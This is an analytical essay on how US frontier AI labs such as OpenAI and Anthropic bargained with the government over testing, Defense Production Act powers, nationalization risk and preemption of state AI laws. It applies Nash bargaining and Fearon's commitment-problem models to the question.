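# How AI Labs Used Early Cooperation to Bargain over the Terms of State Involvement

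## The forms state involvement can take

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The leading American labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; and Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok. Private shareholders own all of them. From late 2024 these companies sought closer ties with the US government while arguing that their technology would become decisive for national security. A government that accepts this argument can ask the labs for information, buy from them, regulate them, take shares in them, order them to produce, or own them outright.

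The labs put much of what they wanted in writing in early 2025. OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint on January 13. On February 6, the White House asked the public what should go into the AI Action Plan that President Trump had ordered two weeks before. Anthropic replied on March 6 and OpenAI on March 13. The request had drawn 10,068 responses when it closed on March 15, according to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the federal archive of the comments.

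### From information sharing to ownership

The loosest arrangement is a partnership, in which a lab and the government exchange information, access or resources, but the lab stays private and can leave when it likes. For example, a lab may let officials see or test its models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, evaluates models on this basis, and an executive order of June 2026 extended the practice. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the order rejected licensing for frontier models and created a voluntary 30-day route for labs to give the government access before release, with classified testing and confidentiality protections. In practice, labs may be less free to leave than they appear. The article also relays reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access,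 whatever the formal rule.

In procurement, the state buys a lab's products or services under a contract. The contract sets what each side may do, and either side can decline to renew it. Binding rules apply whether or not the lab agrees to them, but the lab can still build and sell what it likes within them.

A shareholding makes the state a part owner. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) recounts that for decades the US government offered companies grants and tax incentives and generally avoided owning their shares. The Trump administration broke with that practice in the summer of 2025, when it announced a stake in the mining company MP Materials and then took 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel. By June 2026 Trump was showing interest in stakes in the AI labs too. The control a minority stake gives the state depends on the rights attached to the shares.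 A "golden share," a special class with a veto over major decisions, can give it more power than a much larger holding of ordinary shares.

In compelled production, the government orders a company to accept a contract and fill it. This overrides its choice of customer but doesn't change who owns the company. In nationalization, the state takes ownership or full control of a private company or its key assets.

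| Arrangement | Who owns the lab? | Who decides how models are used? | Who decides what is built? | Who pays? | Can the lab leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary information sharing | Private shareholders | The lab | The lab | Mostly the lab | Yes, at any time |
| Purchase contract | Private shareholders | Both, through the contract | The lab, apart from custom work | The state, as customer | Yes, when the contract allows |
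| Binding rules | Private shareholders | The lab, within the law | The lab, within the law | The lab | Only by giving up the regulated activity |
| Minority shareholding | Private shareholders and the state | Management, unless the state's shares carry a veto | Management, with the same exception | The state, if it buys its shares | Only if the state sells or gives up its stake |
| Compelled production | Private shareholders | In dispute | The state, for the work it orders | The state, as customer | No |
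| Full ownership | The state | The state | The state | The state | No |

As the table shows, a state may have a great deal of control over a model without owning any of the company, while a tenth of the shares may give it no say. In 2026 the government, which owned no part of Anthropic, directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public version of one of the company's most capable models, because of a reported way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review reports that Amazon's cloud business had raised the concern with officials, and concludes that the contest between labs and the state is now about who decides when a model is safe to release, more than about ownership.

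### The state's legal tools

The main statute for directing a private company's work is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. The Act began with seven sets of powers, but according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII in 1953 and let the rest expire, including the power to requisition property. The president can therefore use the current Act to direct a company's work but not to seize the company.

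The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the surviving titles. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and prioritize them over other work. Title III authorizes loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies to expand the production of critical goods. Title VII contains definitions and various separate powers, including the power to gather information, which President Biden relied on in his 2023 executive order on AI. That order, since rescinded, required developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

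Title I is far more coercive, and is probably the part of the Act the Pentagon had in mind when it threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026. The next day, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein distinguished two powers within Title I in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026). A priority order puts the government ahead of other customers for something the company already sells, which for a lab would mean first access to the same model its other customers use. Agencies issue these orders routinely, and the orders' legality is well established. The broader power lets the president make a company accept a contract, and lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he finds necessary for national defense. The government used this power to ration aluminum and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical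 supplies during the coronavirus pandemic, but its outer limits remain largely untested.

A lab's grounds for refusing an order depend largely on whether the order demands an existing product or a new one. Suppose the government wants a model without the lab's use restrictions, the terms that say what a customer may not do with it. The government can argue that it is ordering the same model, with the same weights, on different terms of sale. The lab can answer that the restrictions are part of the service and that it sells the unrestricted version to nobody. Federal regulations help the lab somewhat, because by default a company may reject an order for an item it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale. But the Commerce Department can direct otherwise, and Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government in this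 case.

An order to train the lab's limits out of the model looks much more like a demand for a new product. The government could still argue from the Act's text, because its definition of "services" covers the development of critical technology. The "major questions" doctrine weighs against that argument, since it makes courts distrust claims of vast power drawn from ambiguous text. Rozenshtein also points to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, though under a weaker statute than the Defense Production Act. Forced retraining would also raise a free speech problem, because nobody has settled whether a lab's training choices are protected expression.

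Another condition in Title I is hard to apply to software. The president must find that the material is "scarce and critical," and that the country cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Copying a model costs very little, but the chips that run it are scarce, so the government could more easily make this finding about computing capacity than about the model itself.

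Congress may narrow the title further. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would confine its use to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The limit might not constrain the president much, because he declares national emergencies himself. Most of the Act's powers are also temporary. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the September 2026 stopgap funding law, extends them only to December 11, 2026.

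The Act can still be useful to the government despite these doubts. Refusing an order can bring criminal penalties, so a lab would probably comply under protest and go straight to court. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, as saying that having a power available sometimes gives the government enough leverage to get a result through consultation, without invoking it.

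Taking a lab outright would require a different legal basis, eminent domain, which is the government's power to seize private property for public use without the owner's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Takings Clause of the Constitution and Eminent Domain* (2023) explains that the Fifth Amendment obliges the government to pay "just compensation." A president would normally need authorization from Congress. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman had no authority of his own to seize the country's steel mills. The owners and the government would then dispute the price, which depends heavily on guesses about what the lab's future models will earn and on whether its researchers, who are free to resign, would stay. The Cairo Review lists liability, intellectual property and antitrust as further questions that no one could resolve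 quickly.

It is also unclear which measures short of nationalization count as a taking. An article in Reason (2026) argues that Senator Bernie Sanders's plan to transfer half the stock of the major AI companies to the government would violate the Fifth Amendment. Even an ordinary transparency rule might raise the same problem. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) warns that forcing companies to reveal trade secrets to the public could be unconstitutional, and xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law that requires developers to publish information about their training data.

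The government's everyday leverage comes from its purchases. It can make a contract conditional on which uses the lab permits, how the lab secures the model, or who may work on it. In January 2026, for example, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the Pentagon's AI contracts adopt "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Contract conditions raise fewer legal problems than the other tools because they bind a lab only if it signs. But Congress has not set substantive rules for military AI, so the terms depend on what current officials want, and a lab that signs may face new demands from their successors.

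If a lab refuses, the government may designate it a supply-chain risk. This is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from some or all defense work. A Lawfare analysis of the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic describes the procurement power as rarely used and argues that the Pentagon exceeded its statutory authority. The courts have since divided over whether the Pentagon acted lawfully, so it is unsettled how far a power over dangerous suppliers reaches an American company that disagrees with its customer about terms. Designating a lab's product a danger to national defense is also hard to reconcile with a Title I order under the Defense Production Act, which treats the same product as essential to national defense.

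### The soft nationalization argument

Most of these tools leave ownership unchanged, and a government can use several at once. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024) argued that the US government would gradually gain control of AI labs through many separate measures, without a transfer of ownership. The paper was a response to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who had predicted that year that the government would bring frontier AI research into a single state project modeled on the Manhattan Project.

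Cheng and Katzke argue that Washington will want more control over AI labs as the models improve, because American private labs lead the field, advanced AI will affect the balance of power, and the government has for decades treated military and technological superiority as a top priority. A full takeover would be a poor way to get that control, because it would remove the competition that many officials credit for the American lead and set off a legal and political fight with some of the largest companies in the world. Lesser measures would probably be enough. Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of them, each ranging from mild to severe. For example, the government might require a lab to report large training runs, then to get approval for them, then to hold a license, and at the extreme might ban them. Ownership measures range from a minority stake to a complete buyout, with General Motors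 in 2009 and the railroad company Conrail in 1976 as American precedents. Both of those were rescues of failing businesses, so they are a weak guide to what would happen with a thriving one.

The Cairo Review gives a later version that puts the steps in order. The government first gains visibility through reporting and testing, then a say over some training runs and releases, then close integration through classified work and priority access. Outright nationalization becomes a serious option only if those steps fail or a crisis comes. State control did grow up to late 2026, as this account describes, but events did not follow its order closely. Biden's reporting duties began in 2023 and were later dropped, and the threat of compulsion against Anthropic came four months before the order on voluntary access. The growth in control came largely from particular disputes, and some of it was reversed.

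Readers of the 2024 essay objected to its name for this range of measures. The measures include government contracts and some forms of oversight, but most American industries face a good deal of regulation, and many sell to the government, and nobody considers them nationalized. One reader suggested describing tiers or a spectrum instead. Another wanted to keep industrial policy, regulation and nationalization separate, and thought a new term without clear boundaries would confuse more than it explained. There was also concern that people who would accept some monitoring of labs might oppose it under this label. One co-author largely agreed that the term fit many of the individual measures poorly, and defended it only as a rough name for the whole range.

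If every testing agreement is a little nationalization, then any company that negotiates over any rule is bargaining over nationalization, and no evidence could count against the claim that the labs did so. The term is more useful for cases where separate measures together take decisions about what a lab builds, or how customers use it, away from the lab. A restriction on release that the lab cannot refuse does this at least in part, while a contract it can decline without serious harm does not. A lab that expected such restrictions would have some reason to settle terms early.

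## Why a lab might want to settle terms early

A lab that expects the state to want more control can try to agree on terms now or wait and negotiate when the demands come. The better choice depends mostly on whose bargaining position will improve over time. Each side compares the offer with its fallback, which is what it would get without an agreement. A lab's fallback is the business it could do without the government's cooperation. The state's fallback is whatever it could get without this lab's consent, for example by buying from a rival, building its own models or using its legal powers. If the state's fallback will improve and the lab's will get worse, the lab should want a deal soon, as long as the deal will last.

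### Splitting the gains

The standard way to work out who gets what comes from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which considers two parties who could both gain by cooperating, but could do so on many different terms. Nash assumed that both are rational, know each other's preferences and bargain equally well, and he measured each side's gain against what it would get if they failed to cooperate. He then set conditions that a solution should meet. The two should not settle for one agreement when another would leave both better off. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the outcome. And if swapping the two parties would leave the problem unchanged, they should gain equally. Nash proved that the only outcome that meets all these conditions is the one that maximizes the product of their gains.

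When the parties can pay each other in money, this comes to an equal split of the gains. Suppose cooperation adds 40 to what the two would have separately. If each gains 20, the product is 400, while a split of 25 and 15 gives only 375. Each side therefore ends up with its fallback plus half of what cooperation adds. For a lab bargaining with the state:

lab's share = lab's fallback + ½ × (total value − lab's fallback − state's fallback)

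An invented example shows how much the fallbacks matter. Suppose cooperation between a lab and the state is worth 100 in total. Without a deal, the lab would have 40 today and the state would have 20. Cooperation adds 40, which they split evenly, so the lab gets 60 and the state gets 40. A few years later, the state has the power to compel the lab, and officials are willing to use it. The state could now get 50 without the lab's consent, leaving the lab with 10. Cooperation still adds 40, but the lab's share after an even split has fallen to 30.

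The formula also implies that only the difference between the two fallbacks affects the split. A threat can therefore help the side that makes it, even if carrying it out would hurt that side. If the state threatens something today that would leave it 5 worse off and the lab 20 worse off, the lab's share drops from 60 to 52.5 without the state having to act. Nash's original model left this out because it assumed that neither side could harm the other without consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the model to cases where threats matter, such as bargaining with a government that can compel production or blacklist a supplier.

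A lab also takes a risk when it argues that its technology will be decisive for national security. If the argument raises the total value of cooperation by 10, the lab gains 5. But the same argument may lead officials to acquire new powers over labs. If those powers improve the state's fallback by more than 10, the lab ends up worse off than if it had not made the argument.

A side whose fallback gets worse should expect worse terms, but the exact figure of one half is less reliable. It assumes that both sides are equally skilled at bargaining, and much of what labs and the government exchange, such as access for testing or relief from regulation, is hard to value.

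### Why the state might reopen the deal

The example favors an early deal only if the state keeps to it. A state that accepts 40 today could get 70 later, and it may then want to renegotiate. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal is hard to make because nothing can hold one side to its promise once its power has grown.

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used commitment problems to explain why states sometimes fight when a settlement would leave both better off. In one version of his model, a state is about to grow stronger. It would like to promise its rival that it won't exploit its new strength, since that might avert a war now. But no third party can enforce the promise, and the stronger state will do better by breaking it. The rival knows this, so it may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. It need not expect an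 invasion later. It is enough that it would have to accept a much worse peace. Attacking is rational for the weakening state when

δw₂ − w₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here w₁ and w₂ are the growing state's chances of winning a war now and later, c is the harm that fighting itself would do to the weakening state, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight both states put on the next period relative to the present one. Roughly, war is more likely when the shift in power is large and less likely when fighting would do the weakening state great harm.

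For a lab, the equivalent of attacking early is refusing to cooperate while refusing would still do it little harm. Unlike Fearon's states, a lab can go to court to enforce a contract with the government. But the government can change the laws that the courts apply.

Fearon also discusses concessions that themselves shift power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because Finnish leaders feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. A lab that cooperates with the government may be making this kind of concession. Officials who test its models, run them on classified networks and work alongside its engineers learn how the technology works and how much of it they could direct without the lab's agreement.

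In the example, suppose the state learns enough from an early deal to shift the later fallbacks to 5 for the lab and 60 for the state. If the state then reopens the deal, the lab gets 22.5, less than it would have got had it never cooperated.

| What happens | Lab's fallback | State's fallback | Lab's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab settles early and the deal holds | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| The lab waits and settles later | 10 | 50 | 30 |
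| The lab settles early and the state reopens the deal | 5 | 60 | 22.5 |

Let p be the chance that the state reopens the deal. Settling early is then worth 60 − 37.5p to the lab on average, which exceeds the 30 it would get by waiting if p is below 0.8. The lab should therefore settle early even if it thinks the state will probably go back on its word, because waiting is also bad for the lab in this example. If the state learned nothing from cooperation, a reopened deal would give the lab 30, and settling early could never leave it worse off than waiting. If the state learned so much that a reopened deal left the lab with nothing, settling early would be better only if p were below 0.5. The calculation leaves out whatever the lab earns before the state reopens the deal, which would make settling early more attractive.

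A lab can reduce the risk by cooperating in small steps and getting something in return for each. Fearon describes further work in which a strategic concession leads to war only if the smallest possible transfer causes a large jump in one side's chances of winning. Allowing a test of a single model before release is a small transfer, while handing over a copy of the weights is a much larger one that the lab can't take back.

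Some terms may look impossible to divide, such as who has the final say over how the military uses a model. Powell (2006), extending Fearon's argument, contends that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems too. The state could pay a lab to give up its veto, or the lab could accept a lower price to keep it. It is harder for either side to believe that the other won't reopen the question next year.

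### How earlier bargains with governments fared

The best evidence on how often governments reopen such deals probably comes from foreign investment. Raymond Vernon of Harvard described the "obsolescing bargain" between companies and host countries in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, explain how it works. Before a company invests, it can choose among several countries, so a government that wants the investment offers good terms. Once the company has built a mine, it can't move it, and the government can treat the mine as a hostage. Local firms meanwhile learn the business well enough to replace the foreigners. If the mine proves more profitable than expected, the original terms look like a bad bargain for the country. Eden's review of Vernon's books, *The realist adjusts the sails* (2000), gives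 the host government's question at this stage as "What have you done for me lately?" The government then asks for more, from higher taxes up to the whole company.

Vernon's account fit the wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s, although companies fared very differently even then. When Chile nationalized its copper mines in 1971, the American company Anaconda received no compensation. Kennecott, another American company, received nearly full compensation because it had built alliances inside and outside Chile beforehand. These allies could not prevent the nationalization, but they made it harder for Chile to take the mines without compensation.

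Outside mining and oil, the evidence for the obsolescing bargain is much weaker. *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (Kobrin, 1987) examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Bargaining power shaped the outcomes, but it didn't shift steadily toward the host country as it did in natural resources. Where technology kept changing and production was spread across countries, the companies' power eroded very slowly and might even grow. Eden and colleagues cite similar findings from India, where companies with more advanced technology were better able to keep their terms, and from Mexico, where foreign carmakers became stronger after they had established themselves and built ties with local firms.

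A frontier lab resembles a mine in that its data centers can't move and the government can learn from working with it. But it also resembles a high-technology manufacturer, because a model loses much of its value once better ones appear. A state that took a model without the people who could build its successor might soon own something out of date. This suggests that an early deal is safest while the lab keeps producing models that the state wants and can't get elsewhere, and becomes less safe if progress slows or others catch up.

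The comparison with foreign investors also leaves out a disadvantage for American labs, which have no other home government to call on in a dispute with Washington. In the 1980s, by contrast, foreign oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program partly by getting the US government to intervene for them.

### What a contract cannot cover

Even if a state keeps its side of a deal, situations will arise that the deal does not cover. In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) start from this problem to ask when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private company to do so. The answer depends partly on who holds the "residual control rights," the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In their model, the owner of the facility, such as a prison, holds these rights, although they note that the right to use a facility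 may matter more than formal ownership. When something unforeseen comes up, the two sides renegotiate and, as in Nash bargaining, equally split the gains over what each would have without a new agreement.

They conclude that weapons are a good case for private supply, because the government can specify how well a weapon must perform and private companies have stronger incentives to come up with better designs. Foreign policy is poorly suited to private supply because of what economists call "hold-up." If a company ran the State Department under contract, the government would have to pay it again for every change of policy that the contract hadn't foreseen. The danger is greatest with armed forces. A private owner of nuclear weapons, for example, could refuse to supply them in an emergency until the government paid an enormous price.

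Private labs are good at improving frontier models, which is an argument for leaving development in private hands. But the military can't list in advance everything it may want a model to do, so someone has to decide on uses the contract leaves out. One would therefore expect a state to care much more about who controls a model's use than about who owns the lab. The "any lawful use" language that Hegseth ordered into Pentagon contracts gives the state the right to decide on unlisted uses, within the law. A lab that bans a few named uses keeps control over those but leaves the rest to the customer, whereas a lab that can amend its usage policy as new cases arise keeps the right to decide them. For a lab that expects to lose bargaining power, this right is probably the most important term to settle early, because it covers disputes that neither side has thought of yet.

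The two sides can divide these rights between them. In a later lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart compares the rights to any other good, which one owner can hold alone or several can divide. A lab and the state could agree, for instance, that the lab decides when a model is ready for release and the military decides which lawful missions to use it for.

The 1997 model also helps explain why cooperation can weaken a lab. When the government owns a facility and its manager has a good idea, the government can hire somebody else to carry out part of it. It has to bargain with the manager only over the part that needs the manager's skill. If that part is half of the idea's value, the manager gets a quarter of the total. The more the state's own staff know about running and improving models, the less the state would need a lab's researchers after a takeover. But a manager who gets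 only a quarter of the value has less reason to look for new ideas, so a state that wants better models would also lose something by taking over.

This approach assumes that both sides know the same things. Schmitz criticizes this assumption in *The Proper Scope of Government Reconsidered* and examines how unequal information can lead to bad outcomes after the contract is signed. The criticism applies strongly to AI, since a lab usually knows far more than its customers about what its models can do. If an agency doesn't believe what a lab tells it, the two could fail to agree on new terms even when both would benefit.

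### What protects a deal and what undermines it

A statute is the strongest promise a lab can get, because a later president can't cancel it by signing an order. It is also the hardest to obtain, and Congress may add duties the lab did not want. A lab can sue over a breach of a written contract, but a lawsuit takes time and a judge can enforce only what the parties wrote down. An informal understanding with an official may end when that official leaves the job.

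Mutual dependence also helps a deal hold. If breaking a deal would lose the state a service it needs, it has a reason to keep the deal even if no court enforces it. A state that needs other suppliers also has a reason, because if it breaks its agreement with one lab, the others may charge more, share less or insist on stricter terms. Fearon illustrates the limit of this protection with two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings can't deter them, because the one who gets shot can't retaliate. Similarly, concern for its reputation may stop the state from forcing down a supplier's prices, but it would do less to stop a takeover of the whole industry, because no independent labs would remain to respond with worse terms.

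Changes of administration are a more ordinary danger. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes Biden's reporting rule as the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI, and the rule disappeared soon after Trump took office. That change relieved the labs of a burden, but a new president could just as easily withdraw a policy that benefits them.

Emergency powers can override a deal even if the president stays the same. The Defense Production Act would leave the labs privately owned, but *Safety Features* notes that using it could have much the same effect as nationalization. A lab that had negotiated limits on how the state uses its models would then have to ask a court to enforce those limits, probably during a crisis, when judges may be reluctant to overrule the president on defense.

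A rival can worsen a lab's terms even if the state uses no force. *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains* (Eden and Molot, 2002) traces bargaining power to the ability to withhold something the other side wants, and this depends on what else is available. In the example, if a rival's offer would be worth 45 to the state, the state's fallback rises from 20 to 45 and the first lab's share falls from 60 to 47.5. The Pentagon has several such alternatives. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) notes that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all received Pentagon awards with a ceiling of $200 million. In the clearest case, OpenAI reached an agreement on the day the Pentagon cut off Anthropic (Understanding AI, *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*).

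The labs might get better terms if they all held out for the same limits, but each would be tempted to accept slightly weaker limits to get the contract. An early deal doesn't remove this problem. Eden and Molot studied the Canadian car industry, where Ford, General Motors and Chrysler had a privileged position that the Auto Pact of 1965 made official. When Honda, Toyota and Hyundai built Canadian plants in the 1980s, the government had new companies to bargain with, and the American companies had to defend terms they had enjoyed for two decades.

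Competition also gives a lab a reason to hurry, apart from the risk of nationalization. A lab that is ahead today may want to sign before its rivals catch up, even if it thinks the state will never compel anyone.

### The case for waiting

All the numbers so far are based on the assumption that the state's position improves with time, but the lab's might improve instead. Agencies that build their work around one company's model may find it slow and expensive to switch, so the lab can ask for more when the contract comes up for renewal. This is the hold-up problem again, with the state as the victim. Labs may also gain political strength. *The Closing Window* (2026) predicts that AI companies will become richer and more influential, lobby against restraints, and perhaps use their own systems to shift public opinion in favor of continued development.

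Suppose by the later date the lab's fallback has risen to 50 and the state's has fallen to 10. The lab would then get 70, so it should turn down an offer of 60 today even if it were certain the state would keep its word. Here the state is the side that needs an early deal, and it has to worry about whether the lab will honor that deal.

A lab usually won't know whether its own position or the state's will improve. If it thinks the two equally likely, waiting is worth 50, the average of 30 and 70. An early deal is worth 60 if the lab's position improves, assuming the lab keeps its promise, and 60 − 37.5p if the state's does. The average is 60 − 18.75p, which is better than waiting only if p is below about 0.53. A lab that is unsure whose position will improve should therefore be much more careful about signing a deal that the state might reopen.

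Counting on the state's dependence has a serious drawback, however. The more the state needs a lab, the more it stands to gain from controlling it. Hart and colleagues would keep a service inside the government when a private supplier could too easily use the government's dependence to extract better terms. The state may also depend on AI without depending on a particular lab, if another company can provide a similar model after a few difficult months. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude was central to the US military campaign in Iran while the company and the Pentagon were in a bitter feud. The military's reliance on Claude hadn't prevented the break.

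### What each case predicts

A lab that expects to lose bargaining power should ask early for terms that are difficult to undo. It should prefer a statute to an executive order, and a long contract to a short one. It should accept less money in exchange for firm limits on what the state can demand. It should also try to weaken the state's alternatives, for example by opposing broad emergency powers or a government lab. It should cooperate in stages and share last whatever would let the state manage without it. If the state expects to become stronger, it should prefer short commitments and keep the right to change the terms.

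A lab that expects to gain power should do nearly the opposite. It should avoid long commitments, sell cheaply at first so that agencies come to rely on its models, and put off difficult questions about control. The state should then be the one asking for guaranteed access and long contracts. If a lab is mainly worried about competitors, it should hurry when another lab is about to match its models, and care more about winning the contract than about limiting the state's powers.

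Some conduct fits more than one of these accounts. Companies often set low prices to win new customers, so low prices for government agencies are weak evidence of what a lab expects from the state. Ordinary salesmanship would be a much less plausible explanation if a lab accepted less money in return for legal protection against government compulsion.

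## Security cooperation in exchange for relief from state laws

OpenAI made the clearest offer of early cooperation in exchange for legal protection. In early 2025 it proposed that AI companies help the government test their models for national security risks, and that the government exempt them from state rules about the same risks. The exemption would come through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. A lab that wanted terms the next president couldn't cancel had good reason to ask for preemption, because it takes an act of Congress, but that also made it hard to get. By December 2026 the government had testing agreements with all the leading American labs, and the states were still regulating them.

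### OpenAI's offer

OpenAI's *AI in America*, the Economic Blueprint published a week before Trump took office, describes a "voluntary pathway" for companies that develop large language models. The companies would agree with the government on what to test for and how, then test their models with government experts, including people cleared to see classified intelligence about threats. The two sides would exchange information, which the companies would use to improve their safeguards. "In return," the companies would receive preemption from state regulation of "the types of risks that the same national security agencies would handle."

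That wording limits the relief. National security agencies deal with threats like cyberattacks and biological weapons, so state laws on hiring algorithms or chatbots for children would presumably have survived. OpenAI wanted the states to concentrate on encouraging AI use in areas like education and healthcare. Only companies that took part would have received the relief, which gave labs a reason to join even though nobody could force them to.

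OpenAI (2025) opened its March submission on the AI Action Plan with a more developed version of the proposal. It now wanted a single "front door" to the federal government, overseen by the Commerce Department in coordination with the White House's AI czar. It suggested that this might be a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI three months later. Companies large and small would take part "on a purely voluntary and optional basis." The government would use the arrangement to track AI's risks and capabilities, compare American models with foreign ones, and coordinate technical standards. Companies that joined would get threat intelligence, protection for the information they shared, and an easier path to government contracts.

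The submission's central exchange would give companies relief from the "781 and counting" AI-related bills that state legislators had introduced that year, and give the government "learnings and access" in return. OpenAI also asked for liability protections for the companies that took part.

It is unclear how much relief this would have provided. The figure of 781 covers AI bills of every kind, but OpenAI specifically asked for preemption of state rules that "focus on frontier model security." Its only example was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed. That bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI's request may have covered only a handful of similar bills or most state AI legislation. Either way, the count exaggerates the burden, since most bills never become law.

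OpenAI conceded in a footnote to its submission that preemption "will require an act of Congress." The White House office that received the offer could help set up the front door, but it could not deliver preemption, the main thing OpenAI wanted in return. If the labs started sharing access at once, they would be doing their part of the bargain while waiting for Congress, which had promised them nothing.

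OpenAI later sought a similar bargain directly from a state. In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, it proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with the state's rules if the developer had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI models. A state can grant this relief itself, so the proposal avoided the problem described in the footnote.

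### What Anthropic and Google asked for

Anthropic (2025), which filed its submission a week before OpenAI, also wanted the government to test frontier models, but its testing recommendations were not conditional on relief from state law. It asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and build on the agreements the institute had signed with AI companies. It wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the institute, to develop thorough evaluations with help from defense and intelligence agencies. If evidence showed that AI systems posed critical national security risks, it said, developers "should be required to test their systems" for those risks. The government would first need the staff and computing facilities to gather and judge that evidence.

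Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, had made "concerning improvements" in its ability to support parts of biological weapons development. The company had found this in internal tests and confirmed it in voluntary exercises with the American and British safety institutes. It had also tested R1, a model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, and found that R1 answered most questions about turning biological agents into weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anyone can download R1, and DeepSeek had no agreement with the US government. An arrangement in which labs volunteer their own models would therefore miss part of the danger. The testing capacity Anthropic requested would cover any model, foreign or domestic.

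OpenAI thus treated testing as a service that companies would provide for a reward, while Anthropic treated it as something the law might eventually have to require. Anthropic's position may have been self-interested, since a lab that already tests its models carefully loses little from a rule that makes its competitors do the same. But its later conduct is hard to explain as an attempt to gain relief from state laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws in June 2025, and in September the company endorsed California's SB 53, the successor to SB 1047.

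Google's position was closer to OpenAI's. In its own March 2025 filing, Google asked the administration to support preemption of state laws on frontier models, arguing that such rules should be set federally. Google DeepMind's testing agreement with CAISI came fourteen months later, alongside Microsoft's. At least two labs therefore wanted preemption, but the explicit offer to exchange testing for it came from OpenAI.

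### Whether it was a fair trade

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favors AI safeguards, reviewed the January blueprint within days. The review, *Star-Spangled AI*, criticizes OpenAI because it "concedes very little" and wants total preemption of state safety rules in exchange. ARI calls the blueprint a political pivot toward the incoming administration and points out that two years earlier OpenAI was stressing the risks of frontier models and the need for government oversight. In May 2023, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models.

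The first half of ARI's complaint is largely right. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed research and testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute in August 2024, as MeriTalk recounts, so OpenAI was offering to continue what it had already agreed to do for nothing in return. The government would mostly have gained the participation of other companies, which would have had to join to get the relief. OpenAI also kept the right to stop. Calling the relief "total" is fair only if the word refers to safety rules for frontier models, since the blueprint would have left other state AI laws in place.

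ARI thought the blueprint's proposals for sharing information between labs and security agencies were worth adopting and among the least controversial in the document. It objected to giving labs relief from state laws in exchange.

OpenAI's case for one national rule relied heavily on competition with China. It argued that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, so heavy state regulation would give Chinese labs an advantage. In the blueprint, it compared AI to the early car industry, which OpenAI said flourished in the United States partly because the federal government replaced differing state roads and rules with a national system. Members of Congress who favor a single standard similarly argue that it would give developers clear rules.

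A better argument, which doesn't depend on China, is that states are badly placed to judge these risks. A state regulator can't see classified intelligence about how a foreign government might misuse a model, and a model that helps someone build a weapon endangers people in every state. If anyone should set tests for these risks, it is probably the federal government.

But this is an argument for a federal rule, whereas OpenAI proposed replacing state rules with a voluntary program. Under its plan, a company could meet the program's terms by cooperating with federal evaluators, and no law would require it to fix the problems they found. States could no longer require anything on the same subject. A binding national standard would answer this objection, and some members of Congress proposed roughly that a year later.

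### How preemption failed in 2025

Congress first considered giving the labs relief without asking for any testing in return. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. Senate Republicans made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money, and a late compromise would have shortened it to five years, but on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

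The moratorium would have been better for the labs than the deal OpenAI had proposed. It would have protected every AI company, including those that refused to cooperate with the government, removing the main reason to join a voluntary program.

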